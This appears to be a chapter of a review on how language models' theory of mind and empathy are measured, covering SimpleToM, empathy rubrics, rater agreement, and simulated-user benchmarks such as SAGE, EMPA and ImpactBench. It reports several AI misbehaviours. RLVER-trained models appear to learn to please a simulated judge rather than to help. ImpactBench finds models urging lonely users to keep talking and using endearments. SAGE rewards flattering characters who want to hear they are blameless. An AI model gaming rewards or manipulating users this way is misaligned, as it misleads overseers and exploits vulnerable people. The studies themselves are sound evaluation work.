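A reminder is often not enough to correct a model's judgment. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 24.9% to 84.1% but left Llama-3.1-405B at 25.8%. In some stories about health products, models correctly predicted that an unsuspecting customer would buy the product, then judged the purchase unreasonable. Perhaps they took "reasonable" to mean "wise, given all the facts", and it is unwise to buy mouldy chips. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, including whether it was wrong of the character to act as they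 did, but three strong models never got above 30%. People who answered the three questions for 50 of the stories showed a much smaller drop from awareness to judgment. This comparison favours people a little, because the stories had already passed a filter based on human agreement, but it suggests that ordinary readers understand the question as intended.

Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the lower scores on the applied questions. These questions require at least one more step, so some drop is to be expected, but difficulty should only push scores on a two-option question towards 50%, and several models fell far below that. More thinking time should also help with a hard question, but it hardly did on SimpleToM. Setting o1 to a high reasoning effort moved its behaviour score from 58.8% to 60.2% and its judgment score from 32.5% to 33.3%. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*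 (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on other theory-of-mind tests. On Hi-ToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest, although effort made little difference on two easier tests.

Results for the smaller models are more mixed. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, a reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. The score reached 69.7% when they also briefly trained the model on an answered question before each test item, then undid the training. When they instead put an answered behaviour question from a similar story into the prompt, behaviour prediction rose to 66.0%, but judgment fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The example may just have taught the model what a correct answer to a behaviour question looks like, since both scores should have risen if it had prompted the model to consider what characters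 know. Saxena and colleagues warn that an improvement with help doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge.

Difficulty explains more of the failure when the situation is complicated. The DynToM stories follow a character through five scenes. When Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the character's correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in each scene, overall accuracy was still only 42.2% for Qwen, 22.0% for Llama and 14.5% for GPT-oss. The right inferences were already in the prompt, so failure to retrieve them can't be the main problem.

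The same caution applies to *EnactToM* (2026), which has models carry out tasks as agents in a simulated environment and answer questions about what the other agents believe. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks, and none of the seven frontier models completed any of them reliably across repeated runs. Those tasks require coordination under restrictions on what the agents can do, so a model could use its beliefs about the others correctly and still fail.

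For short, everyday stories, then, the evidence favours the explanation that models don't retrieve the inference unprompted, at least for the strong models of 2024. The evidence is weaker for small models and for judgment, and it doesn't extend to situations that change over time.

### From predicting Mary to helping her

Predicting that Mary will pay doesn't help her unless the model also tells her about the mould, and it has a reason to tell her only if it takes into account that she doesn't know. Gu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an athlete's AI assistant has read that his favourite burger restaurant is serving meat contaminated with a banned hormone. If the assistant assumes that he has read this too, it will expect him to avoid the burgers and won't warn him.

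The nurse's email to her ward manager has the same structure. The manager doesn't know about the diagnosis or the Friday appointment. A model that doesn't distinguish the information it has from what the manager knows may write "given the situation on Friday, I need to swap Thursday", which makes sense to the nurse but not to the manager, who has to approve the swap.

How a model judges behaviour also matters for compassion. Suppose the nurse asks whether she was wrong to tell her mother not to worry about the pain. A model that judges Mary by facts she couldn't have known may judge the nurse the same way, and tell her, when she is already frightened, that she should have acted sooner.

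SimpleToM makes these failures plausible but doesn't measure them. Its stories are about what people know, and helping people usually depends on what they feel and need as well. To help, the model also has to aim to benefit the person and identify what would do so.

Some researchers use a stricter test of application, in which the model must change its own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* illustrates it with an opponent who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. A person who notices this will predict rock and play paper, but a language model can predict rock and still fail to play paper. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) reports the reverse in a specially trained reasoning model, which adapted to others better than it could predict them. A model might likewise write the nurse a good email simply because good emails include dates and reasons,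 even if it would fail a question about what her manager knows. Low applied scores are therefore a reason to test a model's help directly, but they can't replace that test.

Readers can rarely tell from a reply alone which step failed. In an example from *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The chatbot Doubao put her unspoken hurt into words. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of solutions. GPT-5 may have failed to infer the hurt, inferred it but not used it, or used it and predicted that she would want a plan.

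SimpleToM's method could separate these possibilities. A tester would ask the model in one conversation what the woman feels and needs, and in another send it her message. If the answer is right but the reply ignores it, the tester would send the message again with the model's answer attached. A better reply the second time would suggest a failure of retrieval. To know whether the second reply was better, though, the tester would need the woman's own account of what she wanted.

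## Rating the empathy of a reply

Most claims that chatbots are more empathic than people come from ratings of text. A rater reads a message and a reply to it, then scores how much understanding and care the reply expresses. This is easy to do because the rater doesn't need access to the model or information about what happened afterwards to the person who wrote the message. But the same reply can get a very different score under another rubric or from another kind of rater.

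### Two replies to one message

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed EPITOME, a widely used rubric for forums where someone in distress posts a message and a stranger answers. Raters score the answer on three things, each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong):

- **Emotional reactions** express warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" only hints at a feeling and gets 1. "I feel really sad for you" names it and gets 2.
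- **Interpretations** convey an understanding of what the person feels or has experienced. "I understand how you feel" gets 1, and "This must be terrifying" gets 2.
- **Explorations** ask about feelings or experiences that the person hasn't mentioned. "What happened?" gets 1, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" gets 2.

Suppose the nurse posts on such a forum about the diagnosis, the Friday appointment and her Thursday night shift. Two people answer.

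| | Reply A: "I feel so sad for you. Waiting for Friday must be terrifying. Are you dreading what the consultant will say?" | Reply B: "Ask your manager tonight to swap Thursday, and tell her when the appointment is. If she refuses, ask about family leave." |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 2 | 0 |
| Interpretations | 2 | 0 |
| Explorations | 2 | 0 |

Reply B scores 0 because Sharma and colleagues count a reply that only gives advice as expressing no empathy. That is reasonable for a measure of expressed empathy, but reply B is more likely to get her to the appointment. A third reply, "Everything will be fine. I understand how you feel. What happened?", would score 1 on each item, even though it would fit almost any post on the forum.

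High scores are uncommon among human peers. Of the 10,143 replies that Sharma and colleagues' raters scored, 6% contained a strong emotional reaction, 26% a strong interpretation and 15% a strong exploration. A chatbot that always names a feeling and asks a specific question would therefore outscore most of these people, even if it understood nothing.

Rubrics also differ in what they reward. EPITOME rates describing a similar experience of one's own as a strong interpretation, while a newer rubric, Lend an Ear, treats shifting the focus to oneself as a fault. A chatbot that claims to have been through the same thing could score well on EPITOME and badly on Lend an Ear, and neither score would reflect that the claim is false.

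### Experts, crowdworkers and model judges

Lend an Ear comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares how three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) and three language models rated 200 conversations, using four rubrics with 21 questions in total.

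They measured agreement with weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of replies that one rater scored *i* and the other scored *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if each rater had assigned the same mix of scores at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the differences, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

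| Question | Expert with expert | Experts with crowd | Experts with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Experts agreed most on features they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed poorly on whether a reply communicated understanding, which is close to what most people mean by empathy. When experts disagree this much, a score for "interpretations" may look precise but depends mostly on which expert gave it.

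The model judge did well overall, but its score of 0.60 doesn't mean it is more reliable than an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of the three experts' scores, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. The worst of the model's 21 results was on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, which is a serious weakness for a developer who wants to use a model judge to catch hurtful replies.

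Crowdworkers gave more generous ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or demonstrated understanding. In one of these conversations, the supporter's reply began "Yea, we all wish things were different".

Automated raters may also score a reply without taking into account the message it answers. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a study in which models tended to ignore what the first speaker had said. A tester can check for this by pairing each reply with someone else's message. For example, "This must be terrifying" should lose its points when it answers a post about a promotion. If it doesn't, the rater is scoring the reply's wording alone.

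### The person who received the reply

For six of the questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from people who had received the replies. The experts' agreement with these recipients was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowd. Experts can therefore agree with each other about a reply and still judge poorly how its recipient felt. A model judge that reproduces the experts' scores would have the same problem.

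The comparison is a little unfair to the experts. Weighted kappa is lower for a rater who is consistently stricter than the recipients, even if both rank the replies in the same order. Kumar and colleagues also suspect both the recipients and the crowd inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of ratings from the people who received the replies. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company brought their own tasks and problems to one of four chatbots, which ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. After each of 695 conversations, they rated every reply and then the whole conversation on seven aspects of empathy, such as understanding their feelings, showing interest and remembering what they had said.

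Users considered empathy relevant to only 45.9% of the replies. An outside rater who scores every reply for empathy would therefore score more than half of them on a quality the user didn't consider relevant.

Poor replies seemed to substantially lower users' ratings of the whole conversation. Users who had rated any reply "poor" or "very poor" gave the conversation an overall rating 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the chatbot and the user's characteristics. By comparison, changing one rating from 4 to 2 in a typical ten-reply conversation lowers the average reply rating by 0.2. The comparison is rough because some of these conversations had several poor replies, and an annoyed user may mark everything down. Still, a chatbot's average score per reply could understate how much a poor reply affects a user's opinion of the conversation.

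Some users' reasons would be hard to guess from the transcript. One chatbot warned that its examples were simplified and left out unusual cases. The user took this as a sign that the chatbot was really trying to understand the request, though the warning would score 0 on all three parts of EPITOME. Another user wrote about their guilt and heartbreak over suing their sister. The chatbot said it was really sorry they felt that way, that it couldn't provide the help they needed, and that they should talk to someone who could. This sympathy should earn a point or two for emotional reactions, but the user described the exchange as a cry for help met with "I can't help you".

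Suh and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict the users' ratings from the full conversation. Its predictions correlated 0.369 with the real ratings and matched the exact rating on a five-level scale 48.7% of the time. A program that always answered "very good" would have been right 46.7% of the time, because 314 of the 672 conversations in this test had that average rating, though Suh and colleagues call GPT-4o's results encouraging.

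### Chatbots against health professionals

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston et al., 2025) reviews 15 studies published in 2023 and 2024. Raters compared chatbots' answers with those of doctors, nurses and other health workers. The questions usually came from real patients. In 13 of the 15 studies, at least one chatbot got significantly higher empathy ratings than the health workers. Both exceptions were in dermatology.

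Across 13 pooled studies, chatbot answers were rated 0.87 standard deviations more empathetic than human answers (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average chatbot answer would score higher than about 81% of the human answers. The reviewers estimated the difference at roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

This result is now best read as historical, because the pooled figure covers only ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The four studies of GPT-3.5 had a smaller average difference of 0.51. All the ratings were of text, so they did not reflect a clinician's voice, face or timing. Fourteen of the 15 studies did not use a validated instrument, and most asked for a single rating of empathy.

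None of the raters had received the answers they rated. Some were patients standing in for the people who had asked, and others were clinicians or students. The choice of rater could change the result. In a study of questions about lupus, rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's answers significantly higher than the human ones only in Chinese, while patients did so only in English.

Howcroft and colleagues report a heterogeneity of 97%, which means that nearly all the variation between studies came from real differences between them rather than chance. The average of 0.87 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular clinic. It also leaves out one of the two studies that favoured humans, because that study didn't report the necessary figures.

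The human replies were sometimes a weak basis for comparison too. Four studies used Reddit, where doctors answer strangers for free. In the best known of these, by Ayers and colleagues in 2023, raters called 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathic but only 4.6% of the doctors'. This is good evidence of how volunteers write on forums, but weaker evidence of how the same doctors would write to their own patients.

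### Newer models and longer conversations

*HEART* (2026) fills two of these gaps by testing 16 models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on emotional support conversations already under way. For each of 300 conversations, three people and all the models each wrote the supporter's next message. Other people then saw pairs of these messages without knowing who had written them and, without a rubric, picked the one that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically.

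They preferred the model's message in 46.8% of the comparisons between a model and a person, and the person's in 35.8%. The rest were ties. The models had a clear lead, but the person's message tied or won in more than half of the comparisons.

In the overall ranking, eight models ranked above the entry for the best human and eight below it. GPT-5 ranked first and Polaris 4.0 second. Hippocratic AI built Polaris 4.0 and its researchers worked on the benchmark, so an independent test of that result would be valuable. The models' lead disappeared in a small set of 20 conversations where the person seeking help was angry, sceptical or resistant. Human responders were more likely to acknowledge the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations.

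HEART also used model judges, which agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, compared with 79.5% agreement among the human raters themselves. When people had no clear favourite, agreement between models and humans fell to 61.3%, and the models tended to choose warm replies that weren't specific to the conversation. Judges from different companies agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. They seem to share some preferences that people don't have, so adding more model judges to a panel won't necessarily correct its errors.

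The conversations in HEART have several turns, but the test scores only the next message. Because nobody replies to that message, a question that would have encouraged the person to share more can score the same as one that would have made them leave. Detecting the difference requires a test that continues the conversation and scores how the other person changes.

### Who readers think wrote it

Readers' beliefs about the author also affect their ratings. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated this effect from the effect of the text. They took 65 patient questions from Ayers and colleagues' study, with the original answers from doctors and ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 participants imagined being the patient and rated one answer from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants the truth about who had written it and others the opposite.

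| | Told that a doctor wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor's answer | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's text received an average empathy rating about 1 point higher than the doctor's. Labeling an answer "doctor" instead of "chatbot" raised the average rating by about 0.3 points, and this effect was about the same whether ChatGPT or the doctor had written the answer.

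The size of the label effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed checks, which included correctly naming the supposed author. Of those who remained, 978 had been told that the author was a doctor and only 476 that it was a chatbot. If the groups started out equal in size, the checks removed many more people from the chatbot groups, and those who stayed may have differed in their attitudes to AI.

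Other experiments had similar results. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes one in which participants received replies about their own difficult situations. They felt more heard by AI's replies, but rated replies lower when they were labelled "AI". In another, AI wrote every reply, and those labelled as human still seemed more empathetic. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that outside readers rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. Readers still rated AI's replies higher than those of human writers when they knew who had written each one.

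### Rating AI higher and choosing a person

Wenger and colleagues asked whether people would choose to receive empathy from an AI. In four studies, participants picked a human or an AI to respond to a situation, read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it.

| Study | Situation | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
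| 2 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Imagined | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | The participant's own | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings in the first study combine six questions, while the other studies rate only empathy. Participants also said AI replies made them feel more heard. Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox".

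The paradox is mild, because a preference of 58% isn't far from an even split, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. The ratings are also hard to compare, because people only rated replies from the source they had just chosen. Someone who picked AI for a problem at work and a human for a bereavement rated the two on different problems, and perhaps with different hopes.

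People seem to care separately about how good a reply is and whether a human or an AI wrote it. The source may matter because human empathy takes effort, which shows recipients that someone values them. Participants rated replies higher when they thought the writer had made more effort, but they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have been answering as though the AI were a person.

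The human option in these studies was always a stranger. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says it is an open question whether people would accept a less skilful reply from someone who knows them well. He adds that frequent users of AI didn't seem more willing to choose its empathy. Wenger suggests that AI may be most valuable when no person is available, a situation the forced choice leaves out.

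### Length and polish

A long, tidy reply can look caring because it seems to have taken time. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, medical students rated ChatGPT's full-length answers significantly more empathic than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers had no significant advantage. But length can't be the whole explanation, because in SENSE-7, where users rated their own conversations, longer replies didn't get higher empathy ratings.

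Ruben and colleagues had assistants code the answers for 13 features without knowing who had written them. The largest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed, at 2.42 out of 3 for the doctors and 1.11 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers were also more structured and contained more validation, reassurance and attention to the patient's particular situation.

An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by correcting the grammar and layout of the doctors' answers without adding sympathy, then trimming ChatGPT's answers to the same length. If the gap in empathy ratings mostly disappeared, readers had been rewarding time and polish. If it remained, the expressions of care would be the more likely cause.

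### What a high rating is evidence of

A high rating is good evidence that readers find understanding and care in the text, but much weaker evidence that the model understood the person. A model could write "Waiting for Friday must be terrifying" from little more than the words "diagnosis" and "Friday", without inferring that the nurse will have been awake all night.

A high rating is even weaker evidence of how the recipient will take the reply, since the nurse might find reply A either comforting or intrusive. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and say they used outside raters partly because asking people in distress for ratings is difficult and carries ethical risks. They also argue that expressed empathy correlates strongly with good outcomes in psychotherapy, but the 2011 review of therapist empathy found a correlation of 0.25 for outside observers' ratings, which is weaker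 than "strongly" suggests. That figure is for therapists, and we can't assume it holds for a chatbot's written replies without trials that record both ratings and outcomes for the same people.

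## Scoring the change in a simulated person

Some researchers have the model under test talk for many turns with a simulated user, which is a language model playing a person in need, and score how the character's state changes. HEART, by contrast, stops at the next message. Tests with simulated users are cheap and repeatable, and they don't expose anyone in distress to a bad chatbot. But the character's feelings are whatever the model playing it writes.

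### A character with a hidden wish

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called SAGE. Its "sentient agent" is an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, given a detailed script.

To write the script, a model first invents a persona from three personality keywords, an age and three sentences the character might say to a friend. It then writes a background story about what went wrong and what the character has already tried. The story includes a hidden intention, which the character may hint at but must not reveal, and describes the replies that will raise or lower the character's emotion.

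The 100 scenarios are divided among eight hidden intentions. In 15 scenarios the character wants advice that will solve the problem, in 12 they want someone to listen, in 13 they want empathy that goes deeper than comfort, and in 13 they want praise for something they did. In 11 they want the other person to agree that they are not at fault. In the rest, they want help analysing the situation, understanding the other people in it or reflecting on themselves.

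After each reply from the model under test, the model playing the user goes through five steps:

1. It works out what the reply is trying to express.
2. It decides whether the reply fits the character's purpose and hidden intention.
3. It writes down the character's thoughts and feelings about the reply.
4. It changes the character's emotion, a number from 0 to 100, by between −10 and +10.
5. It writes the character's next message in a tone that matches the new number.

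The character says thank you and leaves when its emotion value reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation when the value falls below 10. The tested model's score is the character's final emotion value, averaged over the scenarios.

In one example, the character had been going to many events but felt that something was missing, and started at 40. GPT-4o suggested that they might be searching for a deeper connection and asked which piece was missing, which raised the number to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base. The character called the analogy impressive but asked whether Gemini really understood the loneliness of coming home to an empty house, and the number fell to 30. OpenAI's o3 listed four kinds of "gap" with exercises for filling them, and got 45.

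The scores of the 18 models ranged from 19.1 for Qwen2.5-72B to 79.9 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. That version of GPT-4o had 51 successes and four failures in 100 conversations, while Qwen had four successes and 70 failures. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 31.8, so a product's name is a poor guide to its score. All these models are now old. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that most of them were good at praising the character but struggled to offer effective solutions.

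The instructions to the simulated user define the emotion score as how much the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it, so the score is not a measure of wellbeing. A person can enjoy a conversation that does nothing to solve their problem, or dislike one that helps. For example, 11 of the characters want to hear that they are blameless. If one of them had treated a colleague badly, a model that gently told them so would probably score lower than one that took their side.

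### Where the Barrett-Lennard ratings came from

Zhang, Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between SAGE's emotion scores and ratings on a 12-item version of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, and present this as validation of SAGE's psychological soundness. In therapy, clients fill in this inventory about a therapist they have met.

Here DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire instead of a person. It based its ratings on the simulated user's private thoughts, which it had also written, just before choosing the change in emotion. Suppose it writes that the character feels truly understood and adds eight points. When it later reads that thought and rates the statement that the other person "usually perceives or understands how I am feeling", it will naturally agree. The high correlation shows that the model's numbers match its own prose. It isn't evidence that a person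 would have felt understood, though a low correlation would have been a bad sign.

A second correlation, of 0.79, is a little more independent because DeepSeek-V3 read the conversations instead of the private thoughts, and rated how natural, attentive and connecting they were. But the conversations include the simulated user's messages, which DeepSeek-V3 had written in a tone chosen to match the emotion score. A rater could infer much of the score from how friendly the simulated user sounds.

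### Progress in the direction of need

SAGE's single number shows how well a conversation is going but not which kind of help is missing. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tracks three needs separately. The cognitive need is to have one's situation understood or to see it in a new way. The affective need is to have one's feelings recognised and accepted, and the proactive need is to regain the sense that one can act.

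A model creates the simulated users by turning real conversations into invented characters with life histories. One character, Lin Xiaoyue, is 23 and has left her job to study for a graduate entrance exam, but her mock scores have stopped improving. Above all, she needs someone to recognise why she took the risk. She has little need for study tips, and slogans such as "Hard work always pays off" irritate her.

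Before the conversation, a model judge reads the character's description and rates nine features from 0 to 3, including how strong the emotions are, how openly the character expresses them and how much each kind of support matters to them. A weighted total gives the character's deficit on each axis. During the conversation, the judge rates progress and harm separately on all three axes. On the affective axis, for example, a reply gains 1 point for accurately validating a feeling the user has expressed and 3 for reaching a deeper feeling they haven't expressed. It loses 2 points for being hollow or formulaic and 5 for a severe failure. Another model, the "director", uses these results to guide the simulated user or end the conversation.

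The formula gives more credit for progress on the axes where the need is greatest. If the remaining deficit is **d** and the judge's points for a reply are **v**, the reply scores:

$$\Delta E = \mathbf{v} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert} = \frac{v_C d_C + v_A d_A + v_P d_P}{\sqrt{d_C^2 + d_A^2 + d_P^2}}$$

The letters C, A and P stand for the cognitive, affective and proactive axes. (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues store deficits as negative numbers and then reverse the sign, which gives the same result.)

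Suppose the nurse comes back to the chatbot after the Friday appointment to talk about having told her mother not to worry about the pain. The judge puts her deficit at (2, 6, 3). The length of this vector is √(4 + 36 + 9) = 7, so the direction of her need is (2/7, 6/7, 3/7). These invented numbers are smaller than the ones in EMPA, where the average length is about 32, but the calculation is the same.

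| What the reply does | Points (C, A, P) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises guilt that she had not put into words | (0, 3, 0) | 3 × 6/7 | 2.57 |
| Gives her a new way to understand what happened | (3, 0, 0) | 3 × 2/7 | 0.86 |
| Opens with stock sympathy, then affirms that she was right to go on Friday | (0, −2, 1) | −2 × 6/7 + 1 × 3/7 | −1.29 |

The judge gives the first two replies the same number of points, but the first reply's score is three times as high because it meets her largest need.

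The direction changes during the conversation. After the first reply, her remaining deficit is (2, 3, 3), so another reply worth (0, 3, 0) would score only 1.92. A reply worth (0, 0, 3), which helps her believe she can do something for her mother now, would score the same. Repeating the same kind of comfort therefore scores lower each time, which is sensible in a test of emotional support.

The projection can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose a reply resonates deeply with the nurse's guilt but gets what she did badly wrong. The judge could give it +3 on the affective axis and −4 on the cognitive axis. Its score would be (3 × 6 − 4 × 2)/7, or 1.43, which is higher than the score of the reply that helped her understand what happened. Whether it deserves the higher score depends on how the misunderstanding affects what she does after the conversation.

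### Who does well on EMPA

For the published ranking, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues chose 30 scenarios from more than 1,000. Only four are easy by their measure, and half the characters are programmed to reject generic comfort. The final score is weighted 40% on outcome, 20% on efficiency and 40% on stability, and it can go above 100.

Claude 4.6 Opus came first with 107.2, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 99.8 and GPT-5.2 Pro with 97.6. GPT-4o scored 33.7, and the small model Qwen 3 8B came last with 12.2. The companies behind the top three have since released stronger models.

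The weaker models failed in different ways. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 matched Gemini 3 on outcome but came sixth overall because it took so long to reach that outcome. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues describe such models as stuck in loops of validation, repeating low-risk comfort without helping the character move on. All the models struggled most with guarded characters who needed help to regain their motivation. This fits HEART's finding, from a small set of conversations, that models lost their lead over people when the person seeking help was angry or resistant.

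One part of the efficiency score measures how directly the character's state moves from its starting point to its end point, whether that change is for better or worse. A model that steadily makes someone worse can therefore score well on it. Qwen 3 8B got 85.0 on this part, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 72.3, and this accounts for almost half of Qwen's 12.2 points. The effect is too small to change which model ranks first, but it makes the scores at the bottom hard to interpret.

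### Scoring behaviour instead of feelings

Another way to use simulated users is to check the tested model's behaviour instead of the character's feelings. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents a benchmark that tests for 460 beneficial behaviours and 349 harmful ones. These include recommending professional mental health support and making value judgments on the user's behalf. Others concern areas such as learning, relationships, physical health, privacy and discrimination.

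For each behaviour, a model writes three situations and adapts each one for a teenager and an adult. Another model plays the user, including making typing errors. The simulated user pursues a hidden goal meant to lead the tested model to fail. It brings up certain points at fixed turns, so that every tested model faces the same critical moments, and improvises the rest. A model judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Across ten models, this produces 48,540 conversations.

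The models showed the beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of the tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. For psychological outcomes, the figures were 68.8% and 44.6%. In emotional conversations, the models often encouraged healthy ways of coping. But they avoided urging the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of the tests, and avoided pet names and endearments in only 13.3%.

These failures would be hard to see in SAGE, where the emotion score partly measures engagement. A lonely character might warm to a chatbot that calls them "dear" and asks them to stay. That reply would raise the model's score in SAGE but count as a failure in ImpactBench. Neither result shows whether the endearment harms a real person, but a developer who looked only at the emotion score would miss the possibility.

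Some harms also appear only after several turns. In one conversation, a model gave the user a balanced way to think about a job offer. The user kept pressing for a definite answer, and the model eventually told them to turn the job down.

ImpactBench's pass rates describe how models behave under deliberate pressure, so they do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 70.9% of sampled conversations. MIT Media Lab adds that the scores do not directly measure effects on users. For example, a model that passes a test of supporting people's autonomy may not have made anyone more autonomous.

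### Training a model to please the simulated user

Developers can also use a simulated user's emotion to train a model. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's replies receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. RLVER uses the simulated emotion score from SAGE as the reward. A model trained this way may learn to raise the emotion score without getting better at supporting people.

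In September 2026, Huang, Han and colleagues compared RLVER with their new method, CARE, in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. Both methods started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers ran three tests: SentientBench (the SAGE test under another name), EMPA, and EQBench3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and transcript analysis. They repeated each test with three different models as the judge.

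| Test | Judge | Before training | RLVER | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 91.4 |
| SentientBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 98.9 |
| SentientBench | GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| EQBench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 55.9 |
| EQBench3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| EQBench3 | GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 95.8 |
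| EMPA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 83.5 |
| EMPA | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 38.4 |

Training on simulated emotion greatly raised the score on the test that uses simulated emotion. It made no clear difference on EQBench3, where the changes were smaller than the variation between runs. On EMPA, it raised the score by about 11 points under one judge and slightly lowered it under the other two. The simplest explanation is that the model mostly learned to please SAGE's characters. EQBench3 might miss a real improvement, because getting better at comforting someone doesn't necessarily make a model better at analysing a transcript. That explanation is less convincing for EMPA, which also consists of long conversations with a person who needs support.

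CARE keeps RLVER's training procedure but replaces the reward. At each turn, a separate model writes a new rubric that gives different weights to cognitive, affective and proactive support, and a model judge scores the reply with it. Huang and colleagues trained the rubric writer partly on about 2,800 pairs of replies, each labelled with the majority choice of three human annotators. Because only the reward changed, the comparison suggests that RLVER's narrow gains came from its reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

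CARE's rubrics use the same three dimensions as EMPA, so a high EMPA score partly shows that the model learned the criteria it was tested on. The score also depends heavily on the judge. CARE's small model scores 95.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, which would place it just behind GPT-5.2 Pro in the original EMPA ranking, but only 38.4 with GPT-5.5, which would place it level with Llama 3.3 70B. The original ranking was judged differently, so these placings are only illustrative, but a developer could not tell from the two scores how good the model is at supporting someone. On SentientBench, CARE scores so close to 100 that a ceiling effect would hide further improvement.

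### Would a person react that way?

The main objection to scoring a simulated person's feelings is that the score is one model's guess about how someone would feel. HEART's model judges seemed to share preferences that people didn't have, and a tested model could likewise score well because it resembles the model playing the user. Simulated users also stay in character more consistently than real people, who may hide annoyance out of politeness or want advice one day and sympathy the next.

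Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who developed SAGE, first checked how much its results depend on the model that plays the user. They ran it with four different models in this role and compared the resulting rankings of ten tested models. The rank correlations were between 0.84 and 0.94, so the order doesn't depend much on which of the four is used. However, the average score for the tested models was 46.5 when DeepSeek-V3 played the user and 64.8 when GPT-4o did. Spot checks suggested that GPT-4o was more easily satisfied by phrases such as "Everything will be fine!"

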